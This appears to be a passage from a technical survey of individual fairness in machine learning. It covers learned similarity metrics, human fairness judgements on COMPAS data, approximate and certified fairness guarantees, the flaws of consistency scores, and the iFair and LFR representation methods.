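Another option is to have people point out examples that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, call such examples comparable. Both of their methods learn a Mahalanobis distance on an existing representation of the data, such as the lists of numbers that represent words in language software.

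Their method FACE starts with a group of comparable examples. If the members differ mainly in irrelevant ways, the metric should ignore the directions in which they vary most, so the algorithm finds those directions and removes them. In one experiment, the group was 1,200 popular baby names from New York City, on the reasoning that a résumé screener should treat all names alike.

Their other method, EXPLORE, uses pairs of people that a judge has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that two people at squared distance s get the label "comparable" with probability 2/(1 + e^s), which is 100% when s is 0, 54% when s is 1 and 9% when s is 3. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the judge's labels most probable.

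For FACE, Mukherjee and colleagues proved an error bound with two main parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The other is a bias that more data cannot remove, because members of a "comparable" group may also differ in relevant ways. On a scale where 1 means that the metric ignores entirely the wrong directions, the bias term is 0.1 if irrelevant variation is 11 times as large as the rest, and 0.5 if it is only three times as large. They therefore recommend FACE where people agree on clean groups, as with names, and EXPLORE where the labels are noisier.

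FACE and EXPLORE were both tested on word representations, which tend to link African American names with unpleasant words and women with family rather than career. Each method removed five of seven such associations and kept harmless ones, such as flowers with pleasant words. Neither removed the association of men with mathematics and women with the arts.

They also applied EXPLORE to Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight, fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. Predictions became much less sensitive to recorded race and gender, with a score for how consistent they remain when these change rising from 0.865 to 0.987. But the same training method with its original metric had already reached 78.9% and 0.984, so the learned metric added little.

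The researchers also labelled these pairs without human judges. They counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and people from different income groups as not comparable. These labels assume that past pay was fair. If underpayment kept a woman below $50,000, the metric learned that she was unlike men who did the same work for more than $50,000.

### Who should be treated alike

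In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) turn human judgements directly into constraints on the classifier, without learning a metric. They show each judge pairs of people, A and B, and offer four answers: the two must get the same treatment, A must do at least as well as B, B must do at least as well as A, or there is no constraint. The judges may contradict one another, and their answers need not fit any metric.

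By answering "at least as well", a judge can rule out a lender treating a strong applicant worse than a weak one. A similarity metric can't express this rule, because the Lipschitz condition lets the lender treat the strong applicant somewhat worse.

Satisfying every constraint exactly may be impossible in practice, so the method has two settings for relaxing them. The first is a margin by which the approval chances of two people who should be treated alike may differ. With a margin of 0.1, chances of 60% and 50% are allowed, but chances of 80% and 50% exceed the margin by 0.2. The second setting caps the average excess over all the pairs that the judges saw. Jung and colleagues proved that their algorithm comes close to the most accurate classifier within these limits, provided that it can call a subroutine that solves ordinary classification problems. They also proved that the result extends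 to pairs the judges never saw. If the data and the judged pairs are random and numerous enough, the average excess over the judged pairs is close to the average over the whole population. The number of pairs needed depends on the complexity of the classifiers, and the judges' views can have any form.

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), Lahoti and colleagues also use pairwise judgements, which they turn into a graph linking people who deserve equal treatment.

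### What people answered

Jung and colleagues tried their method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether the two should get the same prediction about reoffending. The students saw each defendant's race, sex, age and criminal history but not whether the defendant had reoffended, and they got no guidance about what fairness means. They wanted the same prediction for 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs, about two-thirds.

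This reduced accuracy. Without any constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of defendants, and under the most demanding students' constraints its error approached 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. For some students, the error rose only slightly as the researchers tightened the margin, while for others the best available compromise was to mix the accurate model with random predictions.

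The number of constraints each student asked for explained only part of the difference in error (the correlation was 0.69). With the margin at 0.3, error rates differed by up to 8 percentage points among students who had each asked for about 16 constraints. When the researchers pooled everyone's constraints, a model could match the unconstrained model's accuracy while breaking constraints by only about 0.25 on average. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty.

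The students weren't defendants, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from their judgements. The data also have the inflated reoffending rate that Barenstein found. Since each student judged their own random set of pairs, the study measures how demanding the students were but not how often two of them would have agreed about the same pair.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, did have everyone judge the same people. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the 20 who passed quality checks. Each spent over an hour rating 200 COMPAS defendants on a five-point scale for the risk of reoffending and deciding whether to grant them bail. Their bail decisions were right 62.4% of the time, close to the accuracy of participants in earlier studies. The judges varied widely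 in how they treated people to whom they had given the same rating:

| Judge's own rating of the defendant | Average share granted bail | Most lenient judge | Strictest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 99.6% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0% |

The judges disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, which the vendor decides separately from the similarity metric. They could still agree about which defendants are alike, so their disagreement is less damaging to individual fairness than it looks.

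Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from ratings of individual defendants, treating two defendants as similar if a judge had rated them alike. They argue that such ratings are easier to get in practice than direct judgements of similarity. They used three standard algorithms to learn a Mahalanobis distance from 140 defendants and predict the ratings of the other 60. The learned metrics were only slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the nearest neighbours, but clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was closer to a third.

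Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with the COMPAS tool's own scores and reported beating straight-line distance "by a large margin", but the gains were modest. Their learned metric got 38% of all triplets wrong, compared with 40% for straight-line distance. On a set with clearer differences, where guessing would get about half wrong, the figures were 30% and 35%. The results varied by three to six points from one random split of the data to the next. Learning from risk ratings also changes what the metric means, because it counts two people as similar whenever a judge expects the same behaviour from them, whatever the reason.

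Neither study was large. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) notes that experiments of this kind typically need hundreds of participants to detect an effect, and that online studies at a leading human-computer interaction conference averaged 224.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, recruited 234 participants in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal histories. A model had labelled one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants said whether this difference was fair. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests and a current non-felony violent charge, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, and the others also saw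 the defendants' race, sex or age.

| What participants saw | Share of answers that called the difference fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Also race | 55.9% |
| Also age | 58.5% |
| Also sex | 54.2% |

The differences between the rows were not statistically significant, but over half of the answers accepted opposite predictions for people whom the researchers had selected as highly similar. Either the participants thought that one extra conviction matters more than the researchers' measure implied, or they don't believe that similar people must always get the same prediction. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and a metric learned from such answers would be quite different in each case.

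Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure for this task should include age and sex but not race. The votes alone don't support this, so they rely on legal argument and on the reasons some participants wrote down. In 11 of the 13 written reasons that mentioned race, participants called the difference unfair and gave race no weight. In 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, participants used it to justify the difference, often arguing that a younger person has more years ahead in which to offend.

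The answers may also depend on who gives them. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) examines how judgements of individual fairness vary with the judges' demographics, and how those differences affect classifiers built with the judgements. The method for combining judgements therefore matters a great deal. Jung and colleagues weight each constraint by the share of the panel that wants it. If one panel member in ten thinks that two defendants must be treated alike, the penalty for breaking that constraint is a tenth of the penalty for breaking a unanimous one, even if that member is the only one who has ever been a defendant.

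## Applying the rule to new people and measuring compliance

The linear program sets a chance of a loan for every person on a list, but a lender also has to decide on people who apply later. Chances that are fair to the people on the list may leave no fair chance for a newcomer. Suppose a regulator's metric puts A and C 0.9 apart, A and B 0.1 apart, and B and C 0.2 apart. If only A and C have applied, the lender may give them chances of 0.9 and 0. When B applies, the condition requires a chance of at least 0.8 because of A and at most 0.2 because of C, and no chance meets both limits. This can't happen if the metric satisfies the triangle inequality. Even then, the lender would have to measure each newcomer's distance from everyone who applied before, and early decisions would restrict later ones.

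Lenders train a model on past applicants and apply it to new ones. The model may satisfy the condition for every pair in the training data but break it for other people, and no audit of a sample can rule this out. If one pair in a million breaks the condition, an auditor who checks 1,000 random pairs has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Kim and colleagues add that when experts supply distances for only a sample of pairs, no method can guarantee the condition for all the others.

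An auditor who checks 3,000 random pairs and finds no violation can be 95% confident that fewer than one pair in 1,000 breaks the condition, but cannot conclude that every pair satisfies it. Researchers have therefore looked for versions of the rule that an auditor can establish from a sample.

### Allowing a few pairs to fail

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, no longer require every pair to comply. They call a model h, which gives each person a chance of a yes, approximately metric-fair if two random people x and y from the population satisfy

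Pr[ |h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + γ ] ≤ α

Here γ is a small amount by which any pair may exceed its limit, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed it by more. If α is 1% and γ is 0.05, two applicants at distance zero can have chances up to 5 percentage points apart, and about 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 applicants can differ by more than their limit plus γ.

Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that this protects groups much larger than α, on average, but not single people or very small groups. In the example, the permitted failures could all involve the same five applicants, because any five applicants appear in 4,985 of the pairs. Those five would have the kind of complaint that led Dwork and colleagues to reject group fairness.

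In return, fairness on a sample carries over to the population. Both tolerances grow a little in the move from sample to population, and the sample needed to keep the growth small is of the order of

r² ln(1/δ) / (a² g²)

where a and g are the permitted growth in α and γ, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and r measures how flexible the models are (roughly, how well they can fit random noise). With r at 1 and δ at 5%, a growth of 0.1 in each tolerance takes about 30,000 people, and a growth of 0.05 takes about 480,000, before any constant factor. Pairs that share a person are not independent evidence, so Rothblum and Yona count violations only over pairs with nobody in common. A sample of 1,000 people gives 500 such pairs.

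They also proved, under mild cryptographic assumptions, that requiring perfect fairness can prevent efficient algorithms from learning accurate rules. They constructed a task that a simple linear rule solves with perfect fairness and perfect accuracy. On this task, any efficient algorithm that guarantees perfect fairness for the whole population can find only a trivial rule, with an error rate close to 50%. An efficient algorithm exists if fairness only has to be approximate. For linear and logistic models in general, their algorithms do at least about as well as the most accurate perfectly fair model of the same type.

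### Fairness on average over many comparisons

Rothblum and Yona assume that the algorithm can look up the distance between any two people. Kim and colleagues assume only that a panel of experts supplies distances for a random sample of pairs. The experts' answers may contain errors, as long as the errors average out to zero.

Their version of the condition, metric multifairness, uses many comparison sets, each made up of pairs of people, such as all pairs of a salaried woman under 30 and a salaried man under 30. In every set, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by at most a small allowance τ.

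The choice of sets determines how much protection people get. If the only sets compare whole racial groups, and one group has better credit on average, a lender could treat everyone in that group better than everyone in the other, including the other group's best borrowers. Kim and colleagues therefore want the collection to include, for example, every set that a short decision tree can pick out. People in a set of similar pairs then get something close to individual protection. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.05, so no more than a quarter of the pairs can differ by more than 0.2.

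The number of expert answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets and doesn't depend on the number of applicants. Suppose the smallest set makes up 5% of the sampled pairs, τ is 0.1 and the method may fail 5% of the time. The method then needs about 20,000 answers for a thousand sets and about 34,000 for a million, ignoring constant and smaller logarithmic factors. But each answer is a numerical distance, which is the judgement people find hardest to make, and averaging won't remove a bias that all the experts share.

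Kim and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly checks whether the model clearly violates the limit for any set. If it does, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the violation. Otherwise, it adjusts the model to improve accuracy. The same procedure can correct a finished model's predictions, which requires the experts' distances but not the model's training data.

### Training against the worst case

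Most methods for neural networks penalize violations of the rule during training but don't prove that the trained model follows it. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) adapts adversarial training, which developers use to make image classifiers resistant to tampering. The method, SenSR, starts from a metric that gives very little weight to some directions in the data, such as those that mainly reflect race or gender.

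Ordinary training minimises the model's average error on the training data, whereas SenSR minimises the worst average error on any population within a small earthmover distance of that data. In each round, it looks for similar versions of the training examples on which the model has higher error, then trains the model on them. Moving someone in a direction that reflects race or gender adds little distance, so a model that relies on such directions does badly on these altered examples.

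Mukherjee and colleagues used this method to test their learned metric. Even with its original metric, the method made predictions on the Adult census data much less sensitive to recorded race and gender, but it lowered balanced accuracy by about four percentage points.

In *SenSeI*, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) later directly penalised differences between a model's outputs for similar people. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* compares both methods on Adult with two penalties based on a similarity graph, which links each person to similar people. One penalises the gap between the predictions for every linked pair, and the other penalises the gap between a person's prediction and the weighted average of their neighbours'. The last column shows how many people had a predicted probability more than 0.005 from their neighbours' average.

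| Method | Balanced accuracy | People out of line with their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Penalty on linked pairs | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Penalty on gap to neighbours' average | 73.7% | 18.1% |

SenSR was the most accurate of the four, but it gave half the people predictions out of line with those of similar people. The comparison favours the graph penalties because those models trained on the same kind of graph that the unfairness measure uses. Still, it shows that a model can be stable when someone's gender changes and yet treat people with similar records differently.

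### Correcting a finished model

Petersen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction for models that a company cannot retrain or has bought from someone else. *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman, 2024) describes it as a graph Laplacian regulariser. The correction keeps each new prediction close to the old one but adds a penalty for every linked pair of people. The penalty is the squared difference between their predictions, multiplied by a weight that is larger for more similar people.

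Suppose a model gives two linked applicants chances of 0.8 and 0.4, and the weight on their link is 0.5. The best corrected chances minimise

(a − 0.8)² + (b − 0.4)² + 0.5(a − b)²

and are 0.7 and 0.5, so the gap halves. A larger weight shrinks it further, but no finite weight closes it completely, because the method uses a penalty and not a constraint. Linking only near neighbours saves computation but removes the direct pressure on pairs further apart.

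The same research group later moved the penalty into training, using the training data and the new data together. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues object that a developer may not have the new data during training. They trained with the penalty on the training data alone, then adjusted the model when new people arrived. On 1,000 German credit records, this worked about as well.

Smoothing can make predictions much less accurate. In the 2026 comparison, the penalty on linked pairs roughly doubled the typical error in predicting 10,000 employees' salaries, from about 5,250 to 10,750. Penalising only the gap to the neighbours' average raised the error to about 5,590 at one setting. A weaker setting reduced both the error and the average gap between similar employees.

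### Certificates for individual people

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) replaces the numerical metric with a logical rule. A regulator might declare two people similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and differ by no more than a set amount on each numerical attribute, such as income. The company that holds the records then trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a representation, to place similar people close together. A second company trains a classifier on the representations.

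To certify an applicant, the data holder computes the greatest possible distance between her representation and that of any similar person, including people who aren't in the data. Standard software can solve this optimisation problem exactly. The data holder passes on the representation and that distance, which serves as a radius. The second company then checks whether its classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the radius. If it does, everyone the rule counts as similar to her gets the same decision. The second company doesn't need to know the regulator's rule or see her original record.

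Across five datasets, this method increased the number of certified people by up to 72.6% compared with standard representation learning, among people not seen in training. A certificate is much stronger evidence than a sample of pairs, because it covers an infinite number of possible people. But it only compares one applicant with those similar to her. Any fixed rule has to switch from no to yes somewhere, and applicants close to that point can't get a certificate. The calculation is also conservative, so some applicants whom the classifier treats fairly don't get one either.

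*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Wicker and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and Sun (2025) that provides provable guarantees for deep networks, by certifying them or by building fairness into their training. Lv and colleagues address a different problem, that applicants can change their records. If a lender's rule is individually fair, applicants can learn what to imitate from one known success. An applicant whose reported record is 0.05 away from that of someone with a 90% chance of a loan must get at least an 85% chance, even if the reported income is inflated. Lv and colleagues train the classifier on simulated applicants who copy accepted neighbours in this way.

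### The consistency score

To report how fair a model is, researchers often use consistency, which compares each person's prediction with those of the k people nearest to them:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (average of ŷⱼ over the k nearest neighbours of i) |

Here n is the number of people and ŷᵢ is the prediction for person i. A refused applicant whose five nearest neighbours include four approved ones has a gap of 0.8. In a group of 1,000 people where nobody else had a gap, this would lower the score from 1 to 0.9992. Lahoti and colleagues use versions of this score for both of their methods.

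AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, computes consistency with five neighbours by default. An older page of the AIF360 documentation, which credits the score to Zemel and colleagues (2013), gives a formula that adds up the neighbours' predictions instead of averaging them. Under that formula, a model that approves everyone would score 0.2, and one that refuses everyone would score 1. Anyone comparing consistency scores from different papers therefore has to check how each was computed.

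Even the correct formula gives a perfect score to any model that treats everyone the same. Fleisher's college that rejects every applicant and a court tool that labels every defendant high-risk would both score 1.

The score is also inflated when one outcome is rare. If a lender ignores applicants' records and approves each with probability p, the expected score is 1 − 2p(1 − p). This lottery scores 0.5 at an approval rate of 50%, but 0.96 at 2%. A model that scores 0.96 at a 2% approval rate has therefore not been shown to treat similar people alike.

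Averaging can also hide large gaps for a few people. A model that treats 990 people exactly like their neighbours and ten the opposite way scores 0.99, the same as a model with a gap of 0.01 for everyone. Gaps can cancel within one person's neighbourhood too. If an applicant's chance is 0.5 and her two neighbours' chances are 0.1 and 0.9, her gap is zero, although she differs by 0.4 from each of them.

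A k-nearest-neighbour graph compares each person with k others, however far away they are. A graph with a maximum distance avoids comparing people who have little in common, but it may leave some people with no one to be compared to. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* reports that this happened to about a quarter of the people tested in a dataset of 481 heart patients. Their gaps are zero by definition, so they appear to be treated perfectly fairly.

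### Alternatives to consistency

According to Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) are concerned in *Beyond Consistency* that averaging consistency scores hides information and that the score is sensitive to the choice of metric. Waller and colleagues instead compute a consistency score for each person, which for yes-or-no decisions is the share of that person's neighbours who got the same decision. Their Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose score meets a threshold.

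Suppose two models both have an average consistency of 0.9. Under the first, each person gets the same decision as nine of their ten neighbours. Under the second, 900 of 1,000 people get the same decision as all their neighbours and 100 get a different decision from all of theirs. With a threshold of 0.5, the Proportional Consistency Score is 1 for the first model and 0.9 for the second. The second model scores lower because of those 100 people, but a model that refuses everyone still scores 1.

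The choice of measure affects which people appear badly treated. The 2026 comparison also scored each person by the gap between their predicted probability and their neighbours' average. These scores correlated only modestly with Waller and colleagues' scores on the Adult data, and hardly at all in many tests on the COMPAS data. A defendant whose predicted risk is 51% while all her neighbours are at 49% has a small gap, but with a 50% cut-off she is the only one labelled high-risk, and the label probably matters more to her than the gap.

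Pérez-Peralta and colleagues test the Lipschitz condition directly. For every pair of people, they divide the difference in predictions by the distance between them, and report the 99th percentile of these ratios. A model passes if this value is at most 1. The 99th percentile is more stable than the largest ratio, but it leaves out the worst 1% of pairs, so it has the same weakness as Rothblum and Yona's α.

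Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues studied a similarly named measure, prediction consistency, which counts how often a prediction stays the same when someone's recorded sex or age changes. On the German credit data, an ordinary logistic regression did as well as the fairness methods for some of these attributes. To measure what a method adds, they propose a score based on similar pairs of people with different true outcomes. It counts how often the model gives both people the same prediction, then subtracts the figure for the same model without the fairness penalty. The gains were small even where prediction consistency was high. A model that refuses everyone would do well on this score, so the score still needs to be reported with accuracy.

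Ben-David and colleagues propose ways to compare classifiers that are not perfectly fair, and to measure how the harm is spread across groups while keeping the evidence about each individual. None of these measures has become standard, and *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that studies apply individual fairness measures inconsistently, with none standing out.

### A test with a language model

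Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Fair Prompting*, put the Lipschitz condition into the instructions for a language model, Qwen3-14B. The model answered 1,273 multiple-choice US medical exam questions from MedQA. The researchers paired each question with the most similar other question, as measured by a separate text-similarity model. They gave Qwen both questions together and told it to pick out the decisive clinical features, score each answer option and give similar scores to similar cases. When a question appeared in several pairs and got conflicting answers, the model reviewed it.

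Accuracy rose to 84%, from 68% when the model answered one question at a time. This is a large gain, but the experiment did not measure whether similar questions got similar scores or whether the model treated patients fairly. The "individuals" were exam questions, and the condition was only an instruction that the model could ignore.

The fairness instruction may also have contributed little to the gain. The researchers changed several things at once, including the extraction of clinical features and the extra review, and didn't test them separately. The three most similar pairs scored 0.96, 0.90 and 0.83, so nearly all the other questions had partners with lower similarity scores. An instruction to treat similar cases alike has little relevance when the cases aren't very similar. Testing individual fairness in a medical model would mean giving it pairs of patients who differ only in ways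 that shouldn't affect their care, and comparing the treatments it recommends.

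## iFair: soft assignment to learned prototypes

Some methods change people's records before a decision model uses them. If two similar applicants end up with nearly identical records, a lender's model has little basis for treating them differently. iFair builds on one such method, LFR, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). Three of the paper's five authors, including Dwork, had worked on the original framework, and they wanted a method that relied less on a ready-made metric and also worked for new people.

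### LFR and its three goals

LFR learns a small number of prototypes, which are points in the same space as people's records. Each person belongs to every prototype to some degree, with weights that sum to 1 and are larger for nearer prototypes. Training balances three goals, each with its own loss:

- The average weight on each prototype should be the same for the protected group as for everyone else. The loss adds up the differences.
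- A record rebuilt from the prototypes should resemble the original. The loss adds up the squared differences.
- Predictions should be accurate. Each prototype has its own chance of a yes, and a person's predicted chance is the weighted average of these.

The first goal produces statistical parity in the predictions. Suppose there are two prototypes, with approval chances of 0.9 and 0.2, and the average weights in both groups are 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Both groups then have an average approval chance of 0.48. A lender that approves applicants by lottery, with their predicted chances, keeps this parity, but a lender that approves everyone above a cut-off may lose it.

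None of the losses measures individual fairness directly. Instead, Zemel and colleagues apply the same mapping to everyone in a group, so nearby records get similar weights.

They tested LFR on German credit records, the Adult census data and the hospital records of 147,473 patients. It made the gap between groups very small while keeping accuracy fairly high, and it had better consistency than the three methods they compared it with. On Adult, the average weights of men and women differed by at most 0.0027 on any prototype. The new records also worked for a second task, predicting age. A simple model that used them was less than 7% less accurate and more than 97% less biased than one that used the original records.

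A later paper, *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020), used the COMPAS data to compare an ordinary logistic regression with LFR and two other methods for reducing group bias. All three methods reduced group bias but tended to make violations of individual fairness worse.

Lahoti and colleagues objected that LFR handles only yes-or-no decisions, requires the single protected group to be specified in advance, and has three goals that conflict with one another. iFair therefore drops the parity and accuracy goals, keeps the goal of reconstructing the records, and adds a loss for individual fairness.

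### How iFair rebuilds a record

iFair turns a record x into a new record in three steps.

1. It measures the distance from x to each prototype v. Each column n of the record has a learned weight αₙ, and the usual form of the distance is d(x, v) = √(Σₙ αₙ(xₙ − vₙ)²).
2. It turns the K distances into K weights that sum to 1, using a formula called softmax. The weight on prototype k is exp(−d(x, vₖ)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the prototypes.
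3. It adds up the prototypes, each multiplied by its weight. The sum is the new record.

A new applicant's record goes through the same steps, and nobody has to compare it with those of earlier applicants.

Training chooses the prototypes and the column weights to minimise

λ · (data loss) + μ · (fairness loss)

The data loss is the sum of squared differences between the original and new records, over all people and columns. The fairness loss takes every pair of people, subtracts the distance between their original records from the distance between their new ones, and sums the squared results. The distance between the original records leaves out the protected attributes. The user sets λ and μ, the weights on the two losses.

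Lahoti and colleagues minimise the total loss with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses its recent steps to estimate how the loss curves and so how far to move next. Their version of the COMPAS data has 431 columns, so with 30 prototypes and one set of column weights, the algorithm adjusts 13,361 numbers. Each new record is still simple, because its 30 prototype weights sum to 1 and so 29 of them determine the whole record.

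### Four records and two prototypes

Suppose records have a single column with a weight of 1, and there are prototypes at 0 and 1. A record of 0 is at distance 0 from the first prototype and 1 from the second. The softmax weights are 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 and 0.269, so the new record is 0.731 × 0 + 0.269 × 1 = 0.269.

| Original record | Weight on prototype at 0 | Weight on prototype at 1 | New record |
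|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 0.49 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 0.51 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The two people in the middle were 0.02 apart and are now 0.01 apart. The first and last people were 1 apart and are now 0.46 apart. The data loss is 0.145. The fairness loss, counting each pair once, is 0.579, and half of it comes from the reduced distance between the first and last people.

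The optimiser can reduce both losses by moving the prototypes outwards, since they don't have to lie where there are people. With prototypes at about −0.58 and 1.58, everyone's weights stay the same, but the new records are 0, 0.489, 0.511 and 1. Both losses are then almost zero, and the new records are almost the same as the originals.

The goals conflict when records have hundreds of columns and there are only 10 to 30 prototypes, because the new records can't keep all the original information. The losses determine what they keep.

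### Dissimilar people must stay dissimilar

Lahoti and colleagues define a mapping φ as individually fair if, for every pair of people,

|d(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)) − d(xᵢ*, xⱼ*)| ≤ ε

where x* is a record without its protected attributes and ε is a small allowance. Dwork and colleagues' condition sets only an upper limit on how far apart two people's treatment may be, whereas this definition also sets a lower one. If two applicants are 0.6 apart and ε is 0.1, their new records must be between 0.5 and 0.7 apart. Giving everyone the same record would satisfy Dwork and colleagues but not this definition.

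The lower limit keeps the new records useful. A lender can still tell strong applicants from weak ones, and someone else can use the same records for a different task.

It also preserves differences that shouldn't matter. If two applicants have identical finances and are 0.6 apart only because of their postcodes, the definition requires their new records to stay at least 0.5 apart. The optimiser can avoid this by giving postcode a column weight near zero, but neither loss includes the link between postcode and race. Lahoti and colleagues say that a method should ideally account for such correlated attributes, but that the people who specify the protected attributes usually leave them out.

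Learned column weights also weaken the lower limit, because Lahoti and colleagues' loss uses the same weights to measure distances between the original records and between the new ones. If all the weights fell to zero, every distance would be zero, and so would the fairness loss. In the four-record example, everyone's new record would be 0.5. Only the data loss, which would rise from 0.145 to 0.50, penalizes this.

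The definition covers every pair of people, but training only minimises a penalty summed over pairs, so a few pairs can end up far outside the allowance if the others fit well. Ruoss and colleagues add that methods with nonlinear steps, such as LFR and iFair, can't be certified efficiently, unlike their own networks.

The definition also applies to records rather than decisions, so a cut-off can still separate similar people. A lender that approves everyone above 0.5 would accept one of the two people in the middle of the example and refuse the other.

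iFair would give more protection if it drew one prototype at random for each person, using the softmax weights as probabilities, and told the lender only which prototype it had drawn. Suppose two people are d apart under the learned distance. By the triangle inequality, their distances to any prototype differ by at most d, so each exp(−distance) term, and the sum of those terms, differs between them by a factor of at most e^d. Each softmax weight therefore differs by a factor of at most e^(2d), which is the ratio version of Dwork and colleagues' condition with the distance doubled. The lender's decisions would satisfy the same condition because they would depend on the person only through the drawn prototype. iFair instead gives the lender the weighted average of the prototypes. This usually reveals the weights, and a lender that acts on them can separate people as sharply as it likes.

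### Leaving race and gender out of the distance

iFair measures how far apart people should be without using their protected attributes. If gender also has a column weight of zero, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical get the same softmax weights and therefore exactly the same new record. Even the gender column is the same, since it becomes a weighted average of the prototypes' values. A model that sees only the new records can't treat the two differently.

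Lahoti and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial people with two ordinary attributes and one protected attribute. They assigned the protected attribute at random in one version of the data and tied it to one of the ordinary attributes in the other two. The iFair records stayed nearly the same in all three versions, while LFR's changed markedly. iFair also had better accuracy and consistency, while LFR had better statistical parity.

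With this design, an employer doesn't need to decide beforehand which gender to protect, and can protect women in one job search and men in another.

iFair uses one set of weights for everybody, which is a drawback when the same attribute means different things in different groups, as with Dwork and colleagues' engineering and finance students. In Zemel and colleagues' example, high grades in economics predict success at university in one community and excellence in sports predicts it in another. iFair can't count economics more for some people and sports more for others. An extended version of LFR handles this by learning separate column weights for the protected group and for everyone else, but applying them requires knowing each person's group. On the Adult dataset, men's and women's weights differed most on "never married", which counted for more among women.

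In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that both LFR and iFair use a simplified metric, which greatly limits Dwork and colleagues' original idea. To show the problem, they built artificial admissions data in which one group's scores for tests, essays and activities are inflated by a standard deviation. Members of that group can complete graduate school if their academic and other scores total at least 1, while the other group needs a total of at least 0.

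Suppose two applicants, one from each group, have the same scores and a total of 0.5. Under iFair's distance they are identical, but only one would finish, so any method that treats them alike is wrong about one of them. When Lahoti and colleagues ran iFair on these data, its new records mixed the two groups well but didn't bring the deserving members of each group close together. Error rates were similar in both groups, and fairly high.

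### Results for classification

The 2019 experiments used five public datasets. Three were for yes-or-no predictions: COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute; Adult, with gender; and the German credit data, with age. Lahoti and colleagues trained logistic regression models on the original records, LFR's versions of them and iFair's versions, then tested the models on people who weren't in the training data.

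Lahoti et al. tried six values from 0 to 100 for each of λ and μ, and 10, 20 and 30 prototypes, for a total of 108 combinations. They chose the settings with the highest harmonic mean of AUC and consistency, which stays low if either number is low. The iFair rows below are for the version that starts training with column weights near zero for the protected attributes. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

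| Data | Records used | AUC | Consistency | Harmonic mean | Gap between groups' rates of positive predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Original | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 28 |
| COMPAS | LFR | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 23 |
| COMPAS | iFair | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 16 |
| Adult | Original | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 19 |
| Adult | LFR | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 26 |
| Adult | iFair | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 15 |
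| German credit | Original | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 19 |
| German credit | LFR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 23 |
| German credit | iFair | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 2 |

iFair had the best consistency on all three datasets, but its predictions were much worse. On COMPAS, the original model's AUC was 0.15 better than guessing and the iFair model's 0.08 better. On each dataset, iFair lost nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. By the harmonic mean that Lahoti and colleagues used to choose the settings, the original records beat iFair every time.

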